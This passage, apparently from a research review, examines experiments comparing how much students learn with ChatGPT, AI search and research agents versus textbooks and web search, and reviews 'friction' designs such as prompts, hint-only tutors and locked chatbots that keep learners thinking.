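The textbooks were at some disadvantage. For astronomy, students had 40 minutes to find what they needed in a PDF of a university textbook, with keyword search disabled. The researchers also used GPT-4o to write the test questions, although professors reviewed the final set. Questions written by a model may match that model's explanations better than a textbook's.

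Averaged over the three topics, ChatGPT still had a statistically significant lead over textbooks after two weeks. Yang and colleagues nevertheless concluded that books are better for retention, because the gap had narrowed. But students had learned less from the books in the first place, and, as in the earlier example of Groups A and B, forgetting less did not make up for that.

Within each topic, the researchers found no clear differences after two weeks. Each comparison had only about 30 students per tool, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

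The educators had worried most that students would stop making an effort. Yang and colleagues recorded students' searches, clicks, highlighting and note-taking, and found that students were most active with ChatGPT and least active with textbooks. But this measure misses effort that involves none of those actions, such as spending ten minutes puzzling over one page of a textbook.

The researchers recognised this problem and also counted how many notes students completed. The number differed significantly between tools in only one of the three topics, and they concluded that students had put similar effort into each note. But everyone had 40 minutes, so similar numbers show only that students spent similar time on each note.

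The notes may also have affected the result. Students could paste text along the way, but they had to write their own questions and answers, so all of them did part of the first step and part of the last. A student who asks ChatGPT for an overview of databases and closes the window does neither, and this experiment provides little evidence about what that student learns.

Students with higher grades did better on both tests, whichever tool they had used. The researchers also compared recordings of ChatGPT sessions by eight students with high grades and seven with low ones. Those with high grades spent more time reading the answers closely and going back to earlier ones. The others more often skimmed, pasted text and asked something new instead of rereading. With so few students, this only hints that people can use the same chatbot in very different ways.

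### Adding a chatbot to an ordinary search

Outside a laboratory, students can usually use both ChatGPT and Google. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested what happens when they do have both. At Middlebury College in the United States, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Everyone received a short introductory text and could use the web. About half, chosen at random, could also use AI and had ChatGPT (again running GPT-4o) open in a browser tab.

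Students then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, all but six came back, answered ten more questions and wrote a second essay, again without help. They had not been told there would be further tests.

| | Average without AI | Gain when AI was allowed | Gain in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight after | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.021 |
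| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| First essay, AI allowed (0 to 10) | 5.50 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| Second essay, no AI (0 to 10) | 4.47 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.083 |

The gain on each test is a little over a third of a question. For the later test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 8 percentage points, which is modest evidence that AI still helped after a week and fairly good evidence that it did no serious harm. These figures are averages that include the students who were allowed AI but didn't use it, about 30% of that group. For students who used ChatGPT because they were allowed to, Contractor and Reyes estimate an immediate gain of 10.4 points.

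Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules and look things up during the first test. Leaving out everyone who later admitted this reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Neither students nor supervisors reported any cheating in the second session a week later, so the smaller and less certain gain found then is probably more trustworthy.

The first essays are weaker evidence of learning, because AI wrote some of them. A detection program flagged about 7% of the text as AI-written in the group without AI, and 22 percentage points more in the group with it. The essay results also seem less settled than the test scores. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes reported that essay quality changed little while students had AI, but in the October version they reported the clear improvement shown in the table.

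Students who were allowed AI scored higher than those who searched the web, but they did not rate their own knowledge any higher. This is only weak evidence that chatbots don't inflate confidence, because web search can inflate it too. AI raised later scores by a measured 3.9 points. Students who had been allowed it guessed 3.0, while those without it guessed that it would have raised their own scores by 25.5.

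### Where the time and effort went

Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. Students without AI spent 53.4% of that time on writing and 44.5% on reading and searching. For students with AI, the share spent on writing was 5.3 percentage points lower, and the share spent on reading and searching was 4.4 points higher.

This fits the idea that the effect of delegation depends on what people do with the time it saves. But an extra 4.4% of the session is only about a minute and a half, which is unlikely to account for the whole gain. The AI's explanations probably contributed more to it. Over half of the students who were allowed AI asked it to explain something, while 29% asked it to draft text and 16% to summarise a reading.

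Contractor and Reyes make sense of their results with a model in which students decide how much effort to put into research (reading and searching), *r*, and into writing, *w*. With most of the model's constants set to 1, it looks like this:

Knowledge = (1 + *τ*) × *r* + *w*

Essay quality = *w* + knowledge

Here *τ* is the extra knowledge that each unit of research yields when AI acts as a tutor, and it is zero without AI. Students choose *r* and *w* to maximize knowledge plus essay quality minus the cost of effort, (*r*² + *w*²) ÷ 2, which rises faster as effort increases. Students can also have the AI write the essay, in which case its quality no longer depends on their work and they make an effort only to gain knowledge. The table shows the result when *τ* is 0.5.

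| | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge | Writing as a share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| AI as tutor | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 50% |
| AI as tutor and essay writer | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 | 40% |

A student who uses AI as a tutor learns more from each unit of research and therefore does more of it. A student who hands over the essay to AI loses a reason to read as well as a reason to write, and in this example ends up knowing less than with no AI. Both uses reduce the share of effort that goes into writing, so the shift from writing to reading in the experiment is consistent with learning more or learning less. Only the test scores can show which happened.

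The model also shows why a good student might hand over an essay. The tutored student in the table would write an essay of quality 10.5, but would be better off letting the AI write it once the AI's version reached about 7.4, because that saves effort. Students who value knowledge more would hand over the essay only if the AI's version were better than that.

The model is an interpretation of the results and adds no evidence, because it assumes that tutoring makes research more productive. It also treats all writing as equally instructive, whether the student is working out an argument or fixing commas.

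### Tutoring and automation

If the model is right, what students learn should depend on how they use the chatbot. A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the users into those who had the AI help them understand or improve their own work (tutoring), those who had it do the work (automation), and those who did both. The table compares each group with students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

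| | Tutoring (46 students) | Both (20 students) | Automation (7 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test straight after | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| First essay, AI allowed | 0.09 | 0.89 | 1.50 |
| Test a week later | 0.24 | 0.28 | −0.24 |
| Second essay, no AI | 0.23 | 0.25 | −0.14 |

The automation users handed in by far the best first essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. The model predicts this result, but the group had only seven people, too few to support the prediction. The confidence interval for their later test score runs from about one standard deviation below the students without AI to half a standard deviation above. It is also unclear who belongs in the group, since an LLM that sorted the same conversations put 18 students in it.

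Nobody assigned students to these groups, so those who handed over the essay may have been less interested in gene editing to begin with, and would perhaps have forgotten more of it anyway. The results also don't fit a simple claim that automation undermines learning, because the students who did both had the AI do some of the work and still scored at least as high as the tutoring users.

Contractor and Reyes found better evidence in six other experiments, which randomly steered some learners towards working with the AI instead of having it do the work for them. In four of the six, those learners later did better when working without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found in experiments with 1,222 people that about ten minutes of AI help left them worse at solving problems unaided and more likely to give up.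 According to Contractor and Reyes, people in that research who had asked for hints did 0.29 standard deviations better on the unaided problems than those who had asked for answers, but these people had also chosen for themselves what to ask.

### An average of fourteen studies

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised experiments in which students worked with or without AI and then took a test unaided. On average, AI raised scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The experiments range from mathematics lessons to dental training, and their effects range from a loss of 0.19 to a gain of 0.86, so the average is a poor predictor of the effect of any particular use.

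Most of these students were not searching for anything, but two of the experiments come close to comparing ChatGPT with doing one's own search. In one, 110 medical students revised orthopaedics for a week with either ChatGPT or ordinary internet resources, and the ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher. In the other, dental students completed an assignment on radiation biology with either ChatGPT or a conventional literature search. The ChatGPT group scored 0.52 standard deviations higher on a surprise test, which 70 of the 77 students took.

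The pool excludes experiments on general online participants, such as those by Melumad and Yun. It also excludes comparisons of AI with another active way of studying, such as the note-taking experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues. Both exclusions are reasonable if the question is whether students learn more with AI than without it, but they leave out some of the results least favourable to chatbots.

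### Topics without a right answer

Multiple-choice tests suit subjects with settled facts, but *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026) studied debates, such as whether students should have to wear uniforms and whether bottled water should be banned. The study randomly assigned each of 194 people, recruited online, a topic and either a conventional search engine or a chatbot built on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Participants listed arguments for and against, used the tool for as long as they liked, then listed arguments again and explained their own position.

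The chatbot users gave an average of 2.77 new arguments, compared with 2.58 for the search users. The chatbot users' explanations scored 2.82 out of 4 for reasoning, compared with 2.85 for the search users'. Neither difference was close to significant, although the researchers had expected the chatbot users to do worse.

Yu and Karatoprak Ersen planned for 202 people, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, but they could easily have missed a smaller one. The reported averages and standard errors give a 95% confidence interval for new arguments that runs from about 0.4 fewer with the chatbot to 0.8 more, or from 0.2 standard deviations worse to 0.4 better. A loss as large as the one Stadler and colleagues found (roughly 0.7 standard deviations) is therefore unlikely for these topics, but a small loss is still possible.

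Chatbot users also spent longer on the task, about 8 minutes compared with 5.5, so they found new arguments more slowly, at about 0.35 a minute compared with 0.47. They may have spent longer because they were more absorbed, or just because they had long replies to read.

The choice of topics probably made a difference harder to find. Most adults have already heard the arguments about school uniforms, so they had little to learn from either tool. An argument counted as new if the person had not listed it before using the tool. Most people did not repeat their earlier arguments, so some may have filled the second list with other arguments they already knew. The experiment did not test people again after a delay.

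### Three weeks later

*Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* followed 123 students on an information systems course, who learned about data privacy with ChatGPT, Google, a PDF textbook or no tool. They completed three tasks of increasing difficulty. They first answered factual questions (for example, about what the European Union's data protection law requires), then advised a company on its website, and finally evaluated a privacy notice. Each task followed a lecture and ended with an unaided quiz. The students took a final test three weeks after the last task.

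| Average score | No tool | Textbook | Google | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 (facts), straight after | 60.2 | 66.0 | 79.1 | 82.6 |
| Task 1, final test | 59.3 | 67.6 | 67.8 | 65.5 |
| Task 2 (applying), straight after | 47.7 | 60.8 | 66.6 | 67.9 |
| Task 2, final test | 45.9 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| Task 3 (evaluating), straight after | 46.0 | 42.7 | 41.5 | 41.2 |
| Task 3, final test | 44.2 | 41.9 | 40.6 | 39.9 |

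On the factual task, the ChatGPT users lost 17 points by the final test and the Google users lost 11, while the textbook group gained slightly. These losses erased the ChatGPT users' lead over the textbook group and left all three groups about level.

On the second task, by contrast, the ChatGPT users began 20 points ahead of the students with no tool and were still almost 19 points ahead at the end. The early advantage of ChatGPT and Google faded for knowing the facts but not for applying them, though the researchers emphasise that it faded. On the third task there were no significant differences at any point.

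Google users did their own synthesis but also forgot many of the facts. This suggests that handing over the synthesis was not the main reason for the forgetting. People may forget facts they look up quickly, whichever tool they use.

The textbook group's scores may have held steady because reading a textbook fixes facts in memory more firmly, but dropouts could also explain the result. Of the 152 students who agreed to take part, the researchers excluded 29, mostly for not finishing all the tasks. That left 38 students with ChatGPT, 31 with no tool, 29 with Google and 25 with the textbook. If each group started with 38 students, the textbook group lost about a third of its members and the ChatGPT group lost none. The students who kept working with a PDF through three long lab sessions may have been unusually motivated.

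Barcaui's *Chat GPT as Cognitive Crutch* tested students after a longer delay. It randomly assigned 120 undergraduates to learn about AI either with ChatGPT as a study aid or with traditional methods only. The ChatGPT group did worse on a surprise test 45 days later. Traditional study involves much more than searching, so the experiment doesn't directly compare a chatbot with a search engine. But the result is a reason not to assume that findings after one or two weeks will hold for a whole term.

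### Why the results disagree

The table includes the main experiments from earlier sections that compared a chatbot or an AI summary with web search.

| Study | What AI did | Study time | Test | Result with AI, straight after | Result with AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Replaced textbooks or web search | 40 minutes | Concept map, multiple choice | Better than textbooks, no reported difference from web | Still ahead of textbooks after 2 weeks, by less |
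| Contractor and Reyes | Added to web search | Up to 35 minutes, mostly used in full | Multiple choice, essay | Better by 0.28 SD on the test | Better by 0.21 SD after 1 week (p = 0.068) |
| Yu and Karatoprak Ersen | Replaced web search | Free | Arguments, reasoning | No significant difference | Not tested |
| *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps* | Replaced textbook or web search | 100-minute labs | Quiz | Better than textbook on facts, level with web | Level with both after 3 weeks |
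| Mittal and colleagues | Replaced web search | At least 10 minutes a day for 8 days | Facts and applied tasks | 11.62 against 12.86 out of 17 (p = 0.069) | Not tested |
| Stadler and colleagues | Replaced web search | 20 minutes | Recommendation from memory | Worse by about 0.7 SD | Not tested |
| Melumad and Yun | Replaced web search | Free | Written advice | Shorter, with fewer facts | Not tested |

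The studies disagree partly because they compare chatbots with different things. Chatbots did well straight away against textbooks that students had to search by hand, which mainly shows that finding information automatically saves time. In the table, chatbots that replaced web search never clearly beat it, and they did clearly worse in two studies. The one clear gain over web search came when students had both, so they could ask the chatbot for an explanation when they were stuck and still read other sources.

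That pattern has exceptions. The medical and dental students in the pooled studies did better when ChatGPT replaced their usual searches. Marois and colleagues also added a chatbot to web search, but found similar memory scores with and without it. Having both tools may help, but does not seem to be enough by itself.

Differences in study time explain less than one might expect. Students had equal time in the experiments by Stadler and colleagues and by Contractor and Reyes, but the effects were in opposite directions. When people could stop when they liked, those who read AI summaries finished sooner in Melumad and Yun's experiments, but chatbot users took longer in the experiment on debated topics. Contractor and Reyes warn that their result applies to a fixed amount of study. Their students had little else to do in the laboratory, while a student at home might use ChatGPT to finish early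 and go out.

The results also depend on the type of test. Studies that asked people to write what they could about a topic found the clearest losses, while several of the better results come from multiple-choice questions. Someone may recognise that osmosis involves a membrane without being able to explain what the membrane does. But the type of test cannot be the whole explanation, because the undergraduates who had been allowed to use AI also wrote somewhat better essays without help a week later.

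The experiments also differed in whether they rewarded learning. Contractor and Reyes gave students lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays, and Yang and colleagues paid a bonus for the top scores. Melumad and Yun paid participants the same amount regardless of how much they learned. In the model of effort, a reward for knowledge makes students less willing to hand over the work, so the same chatbot could help a group that is rewarded for learning and harm one that isn't.

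The researchers also asked for different kinds of work during the search. The Korean students had to write questions and answers as they went, and the American students had to produce an essay. Melumad and Yun's participants could read a summary and move on to the advice. This difference is probably an important part of the explanation, because it determines how much synthesis people still do. But the studies differ in many other ways, including the model. Stadler and colleagues' students had only GPT-3.5, whose explanations were weaker than those of later models.

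### Newer models and research agents

Most of these experiments used AI models that are now well out of date. Newer ones should explain things more clearly, which would help students who use them as tutors. They should also write better essays, which would make delegation more tempting. In the model of effort, better tutoring raises the quality the AI's essay must reach before the student hands over the work. If the tutoring gain in the example doubles from 0.5 to 1, that threshold rises from about 7.4 to 10. Better AI models could therefore lead to more delegation or less, depending on which ability improves faster.

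No experiments appear to have tested what people learn from a research agent's report. Researchers have mostly tested the agents themselves. *DRBench Pro* (2026) measures how fully the material an agent retrieves and its final report each cover the points on a grading checklist. The reports did not fully cover 47% of the points that the retrieved material had fully covered. Someone who read the same material could have come across many of those points, but might also have overlooked or forgotten them.

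When researchers do involve readers, they tend to ask what the readers like, which is weak evidence about learning. For *Towards Verifiable Multimodal Deep Research* (2026), four people compared reports by two systems on 20 topics and judged which were more readable and useful, but they were not tested on what they had learned.

The chatbot results may not apply to research agents either. *InterDeepResearch* (2026) reports that most existing systems only let users send a first request and receive a final report. One user said they could see that the agent was searching or reading, but not what it was searching for or reading. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the undergraduates who used ChatGPT sent about six prompts each, and about half of all their prompts asked for an explanation. If that exchange is what helped them, a student who sends one request and reads the report may miss most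 of the benefit.

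## Tools designed to keep the learner thinking

Designers can build tools that make students do some of the work, rather than relying on students to ask a chatbot for explanations. In March 2026, researchers discussed such tools at a workshop on generative AI and academic search, part of CHIIR, a conference on how people look for and use information. When participants listed the topics they most wanted to see studied, the most popular one related to search as learning was "friction", which here means effort that a designer adds on purpose. Liu and colleagues report that participants discussed which mental processes people should not hand over to AI, how a system could get people to do them, and what separates good friction from bad.

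One speaker, the librarian Susan Archambault, wanted research tools to keep the points where users have to use judgement. Archambault's teaching shows how hard it can be to tell whether such efforts work. After lessons on AI tools, students felt they understood the tools much better, but their knowledge had barely improved.

### One question, two tools

Suppose the biology student asks an ordinary chatbot why water moves towards the salty side of a membrane. The chatbot explains in a paragraph that water is scarcer on that side. The student reads the paragraph, finds it convincing and closes the window.

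A hypothetical tool first prompts the student for a guess, and the student writes that salt attracts water. The tool then shows two short extracts. In one, water moves towards the higher concentration, and in the other, towards the lower. Prompted to explain how both can be right, the student works out that the first means the concentration of salt and the second the concentration of water. The tool then hides the extracts and prompts the student for a two-sentence summary. The student writes that water moves to the side where there is less of it. The tool flags that the summary leaves out the membrane, which holds back the salt, and the student adds it.

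| Step | With the ordinary chatbot | With the guess-first tool |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a gap | Learner notices the puzzle and asks | Learner also states a guess, which exposes a mistake |
| Finding material | Tool | Tool |
| Judging and selecting | Tool | Shared: the tool picks two sources and the learner compares them |
| Synthesis | Tool | Learner, followed by the tool's comments |

The guess and the summary have some research behind them. *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (2026) cites earlier findings that trying to answer questions before a lesson often helps people learn, even if they answer wrongly, and that people remember more when they attempt an answer before looking it up. *Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) describes an exercise much like the last part of the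 example. Learners read a technical article, summarise it in 50 to 100 words without AI, ask a chatbot what they missed or misunderstood, and revise. Comparing conflicting sources has the least evidence behind it, and none of the studies described here tested all three requests together.

The second conversation might take five minutes instead of one. The extra time could be worthwhile for a student with an exam next week, but it would only annoy someone who wanted the answer for a crossword.

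### Useful friction and obstruction

In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) consider friction productive when it directs effort towards the task, the user's own reasoning or the AI's text, not when it only makes the chatbot harder to use. They rejected several of their own ideas by this standard, such as shaking the text, capitalising letters at random and replacing nouns with symbols.

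The researchers kept six designs and tested them on 24 people. Each person wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. After an interview and 50 sums to clear their short-term memory, participants wrote down what they remembered of each paragraph. They also tried to pick out one of their own sentences from among three decoys.

| What the user has to do | Recall, compared with the ordinary chatbot | Recognition of own sentence |
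|---|---|---|
| Write at least 20 words to get a reply half as long | Better | No clear difference |
| Draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Hold down four keys to read the reply | Better | No clear difference |
| Reopen the reply every 15 seconds | Better | No clear difference |
| Make do with one sentence per reply | Better | Better |
| Answer questions from a chatbot that gives no answers | Better | Better |

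Recall averaged 0.38 out of 1 with the ordinary chatbot and about 0.78 with the one that only asked questions. Drafting an answer first was the only design without a clear benefit for recall, which raises doubts about the guess-first tool. Chen and Gero suggest that people who had contributed an idea could still adopt the chatbot's finished prose without reading it carefully. If so, learners may need a later task, such as the summary, as well as a guess.

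These results concern people's memory of their own paragraphs, and people naturally remember sentences they composed better than sentences they pasted. Nobody tested what participants had learned about the topics. Participants found holding down four keys distracting, but it also improved recall, perhaps because they gave up on the chatbot's text and wrote their own. Writing without AI produced the best recall (0.88) and was faster on average than any of the six designs.

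*Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which the friction ended once users had done some thinking. The 398 participants wrote an essay on the four-day working week, using four short summaries of evidence. One group had no AI and another had an ordinary chatbot. A third group started with a chatbot that guided them, and the ordinary one unlocked only when their draft contained a position and a supporting point. For each person in the fourth group, the ordinary chatbot unlocked after the same delay as for someone in the third, whatever they had written, to separate the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting.

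| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Unlocked by thinking | Unlocked by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | – | 3.4 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Share of essay matching the AI's text | – | 47% | 27% | 25% |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 28.0 | 27.6 |
| Minutes spent checking passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 17.4 | 20.3 |

People who had to think first sent more messages and copied less of the AI's text than those with the ordinary chatbot. But the timed lock reduced copying about as much, so the requirement to think probably didn't cause that reduction. Fewer than half of those who unlocked the ordinary chatbot ever sent it a message, which suggests that the tool people start with matters a great deal.

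Everyone then checked eight AI-written passages for errors against the same sources, without AI. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66%, with no significant differences between groups. The group that had to think first finished fastest, and Su and colleagues suggest that its early effort gave it a better basis for judging the passages. The group with no AI does not fit this explanation, since it had done all its own thinking and was hardly faster than the group with the ordinary chatbot. The comparison with the timed lock is also imperfect, because the researchers recruited that group later and a fault kept the lock closed for 14 of its 94 members.

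### Prompts during an AI search

A gentler kind of friction adds questions alongside the AI's answers without changing them. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) had 40 university students spend up to 25 minutes researching how AI affects education. All used Perplexity, an AI search engine that cites its sources, and took notes in a separate window. A randomly chosen half saw short prompts above their notes. The prompts seemed to come from software, but a researcher watching over a video call sent them.

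Students first received a prompt to think about the qualities they wanted in an answer. Later prompts directed them to consider whether anything in the answer was unexpected or unclear, and which perspectives they might be missing. The last prompt was to summarize the main points. Together, the prompts gave students back part of the work in every search step except finding material.

| | With prompts | Without prompts | p-value |
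|---|---|---|---|
| Topics searched | 4.90 | 2.60 | 0.006 |
| Queries | 6.20 | 4.25 | 0.053 |
| Critical questions asked | 1.70 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| Sources opened | 3.75 | 2.75 | 0.144 |
| Students who followed up an idea | 80% | 50% | 0.047 |
| Students who added ideas of their own to their notes | 55% | 35% | 0.113 |

Only the first result is convincing. An exact test, which is safer with groups this small, gives a p-value of about 0.10 for the difference in the share of students who followed up an idea. Students were also prompted to do much of what the researchers counted. A student who searches for the disadvantages of AI after reading a prompt about missing perspectives is following the suggestion, and may not be thinking any harder. Singh, Guan and Rieh did not test what students knew afterwards.

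Having a person watch every search is impractical, so the next step was to automate the prompts. *MetaCues* (Singh, Taneja and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool of the same name that combines a chatbot, a notepad and a box in which a new prompt appears about every two and a half minutes. An LLM checks what the user has done so far. Users who have opened no sources get a suggestion to open one, and those who have opened some get praise.

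The researchers compared MetaCues with the same tool without prompts in a study of 146 people recruited online. Some researched whether to ban social media for under-16s, and others whether students should be allowed music in exams. On the music question, people with prompts entered queries that differed more in meaning. The difference on the social media question was smaller and not significant. People opened about as many sources with prompts as without (2.8 compared with 2.5 on both topics combined) and spent about as long searching.

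People who received prompts were also more confident in their opinions at the end. Singh, Taneja and colleagues see this as a possible sign of better-grounded views, though they acknowledge that confidence is not a measure of learning. Searching easily inflates people's sense of what they know, so the higher confidence could equally be a worrying side effect. Participants took a test of what they had learned, but the researchers have left its analysis for later work.

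### Research agents that users can stop

Designers of research agents have concentrated on giving users control. *InterDeepResearch* presents an agent that draws each search and each page it reads as a box in a chart, with lines showing which findings depend on which. Users can stop the agent and redirect it, or select a sentence in its report and trace it back to the evidence. These features give users back some of the judging and some of the decisions about what to look for.

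Fifteen frequent users of research agents rated the system 4.80 out of 5 for showing what it was doing and 4.40 for letting them steer it. They did not use another system for comparison during the study, and nobody tested what they had learned.

*Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared Deep Cognition, an agent that users can pause and whose report they can edit, with commercial research agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Thirteen graduate students each spent up to 30 minutes working on a question of their own with Deep Cognition and put the same question to the commercial agents. They rated Deep Cognition 4.69 out of 5 for the ability to intervene, compared with 3.77 for Google's agent, the highest-rated of the others. They rated Google's report higher for relevance (4.62 compared with 3.77) and coverage (4.46 compared with 4.00), so more control did not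 make the report better in every way.

The students were keen to clarify the question, add what they already knew and point the agent to particular websites, but were content to let it reason and summarise web pages by itself. This is a sensible way to get a report, but nearly the opposite of what would help them learn, because the evidence that automation reduces learning is strongest for synthesis. A "pause" button lets users stop and think about the material, but they can also use it just to correct the agent and carry on waiting.

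### Two tests of learning

Most of these experiments measured what people did or how they felt about it, but Yang, Urgo and colleagues (2025) measured knowledge in *Search+Chat*. They gave 40 undergraduates 40 minutes to learn about diffusion and osmosis. Half used ordinary web search, while the other half saw search results beside a chatbot running GPT-3.5. Each web query also went to the chatbot, which replied with a paragraph of background and a list of related concepts to click on. The design adds no friction, and it keeps the original sources in view so that learners can still find and judge information themselves.

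Students with the chatbot opened about half as many web results (a median of 5, compared with 9.5) and spent 13 minutes reading pages, compared with 21. Two opened no results. Even so, their median normalised gain on the Osmosis and Diffusion Conceptual Assessment was 0.47, compared with 0.26 for students who had only web search (p = 0.067). A week later the medians were 0.38 and 0.17 (p = 0.208).

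The medians were 0.21 apart both at first and a week later, although Yang, Urgo and colleagues describe the difference as less pronounced after a week. The groups did overlap more by then. If every student with the chatbot were paired with every student without it, the one with the chatbot would have gained more in about 67% of pairs at first and 62% a week later, counting ties as half. With 20 students in each group, either result could be due to chance. The experiment had no group with only a chatbot, so it cannot show whether keeping the web results on screen helped.

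The students' questions suggest how the chatbot might have helped. Of the 170 they typed into it, 54 asked for an explanation or clarification and 21 checked a hypothesis. This fits the results from Contractor and Reyes, whose students also did better when they had a chatbot as well as the web. People who spend longer reading web pages usually learn more, but these students may have replaced some of that reading with explanations that answered their own questions.

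The other test comes from mathematics. Yang, Urgo and colleagues summarise an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 students solved practice problems with ChatGPT, with a version that gave only hints, or with no AI. Students with hints did best during practice. In a closed-book exam afterwards, those who used ordinary ChatGPT did worst, and those who received hints did about as well as those with no AI.

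This is better evidence that holding back answers can protect learning than the search studies offer. The result is modest, though, because the hints seem to have prevented a loss without producing a gain. The researchers had also given the hint version the correct answer to each problem and the mistakes students commonly make. Designers of a search tool cannot prepare it in the same way, because it has to respond to any question.

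### How people avoid the effort

Some students in the Perplexity experiment ignored the prompts. One explained that the prompts sometimes interrupted note-taking. Students most often failed to remember seeing the prompts about unclear points, probably because the researcher sent these when a student paused, and a pause can mean that the student is thinking. When asked for a summary, one student had Perplexity write it, then put it into their own words.

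Six of the 20 students without prompts stopped within ten minutes. Four of them entered only one query, the assigned topic, and thought the first answer covered it. Only one of the 20 students with prompts stopped that soon, so prompts may help most by keeping people searching.

People may cheat when rules are strict. Chen and Gero's chatbot required requests of at least 20 words. One participant padded requests with strings of repeated letters and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text, so both met the requirement without thinking any harder. A third complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words".

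The easiest way to avoid friction is to switch to a different tool, which the experiments largely prevented. Singh, Guan and Rieh told students not to use other websites, and Su and colleagues blocked copying and pasting between the essay and other windows. But a student at home can open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. Liu and colleagues list this tendency to choose the easiest option as the first obstacle to designing for learning. People often ignore optional help even when it takes only one click, as most did when researchers added links to ChatGPT's answers.

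Optional friction avoids resentment but depends on students choosing it. ChatGPT's study mode, introduced in July 2025, works through problems in steps, but users can switch it off. Chen and Gero propose studying, over days or weeks, when and why people turn such features on. Until someone does, the results above apply best to settings where a teacher chooses the tool.

### Who needs support, and for how long

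Prompts probably help beginners most. Yang, Urgo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which software asked people questions about paragraphs they had just read. The questions improved retention only among people who had known little about the topic. The MetaCues result is similar, since the prompts broadened people's queries on the topic they found less familiar. But the two topics also differed in how controversial they were, so familiarity may not be the reason.

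By contrast, control over a research agent seems to help people more when they already know more. Ye and colleagues had people use Deep Cognition to answer 22 difficult questions that required web browsing. The agent got 9 right on its own, 10 with help from four people who had middle-school-level knowledge, and 16 with help from four graduate-level users. The groups were tiny and the study measured correct answers rather than learning, but the pattern is plausible because a user has to know something about a subject to notice that an agent has gone wrong.

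These results suggest that a tool should give students fewer questions and hints, and more control, as they learn. Cognitive load theory also predicts that help starts to hinder students once they no longer need it. One of Chen and Gero's participants had already settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it, so the chatbot's questions only got in the way. The student in the osmosis example might have to guess, compare and summarise for the first few questions, then only summarise, and later get direct answers.

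The difficulty is deciding when to withdraw the support. Some students in the Perplexity experiment thought they did not need the prompts because they already knew the topic or thought deeply anyway, but they may have been wrong. A tool could instead base the decision on the student's performance. The lock in *Who Thinks First?* does this within a single essay by opening when the draft contains an argument, but it does not measure whether the writer has become more skilled.

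Singh, Taneja and colleagues recommend gradually removing the prompts, as did participants at the CHIIR workshop, but none of the search tools described here has been tested to see what students do once the prompts are gone. A test would require several sessions with the prompts, then one with an ordinary chatbot on a new topic. Researchers could see whether students still made a guess, compared sources and wrote their own summary without being prompted, and could test what they remembered a week later.
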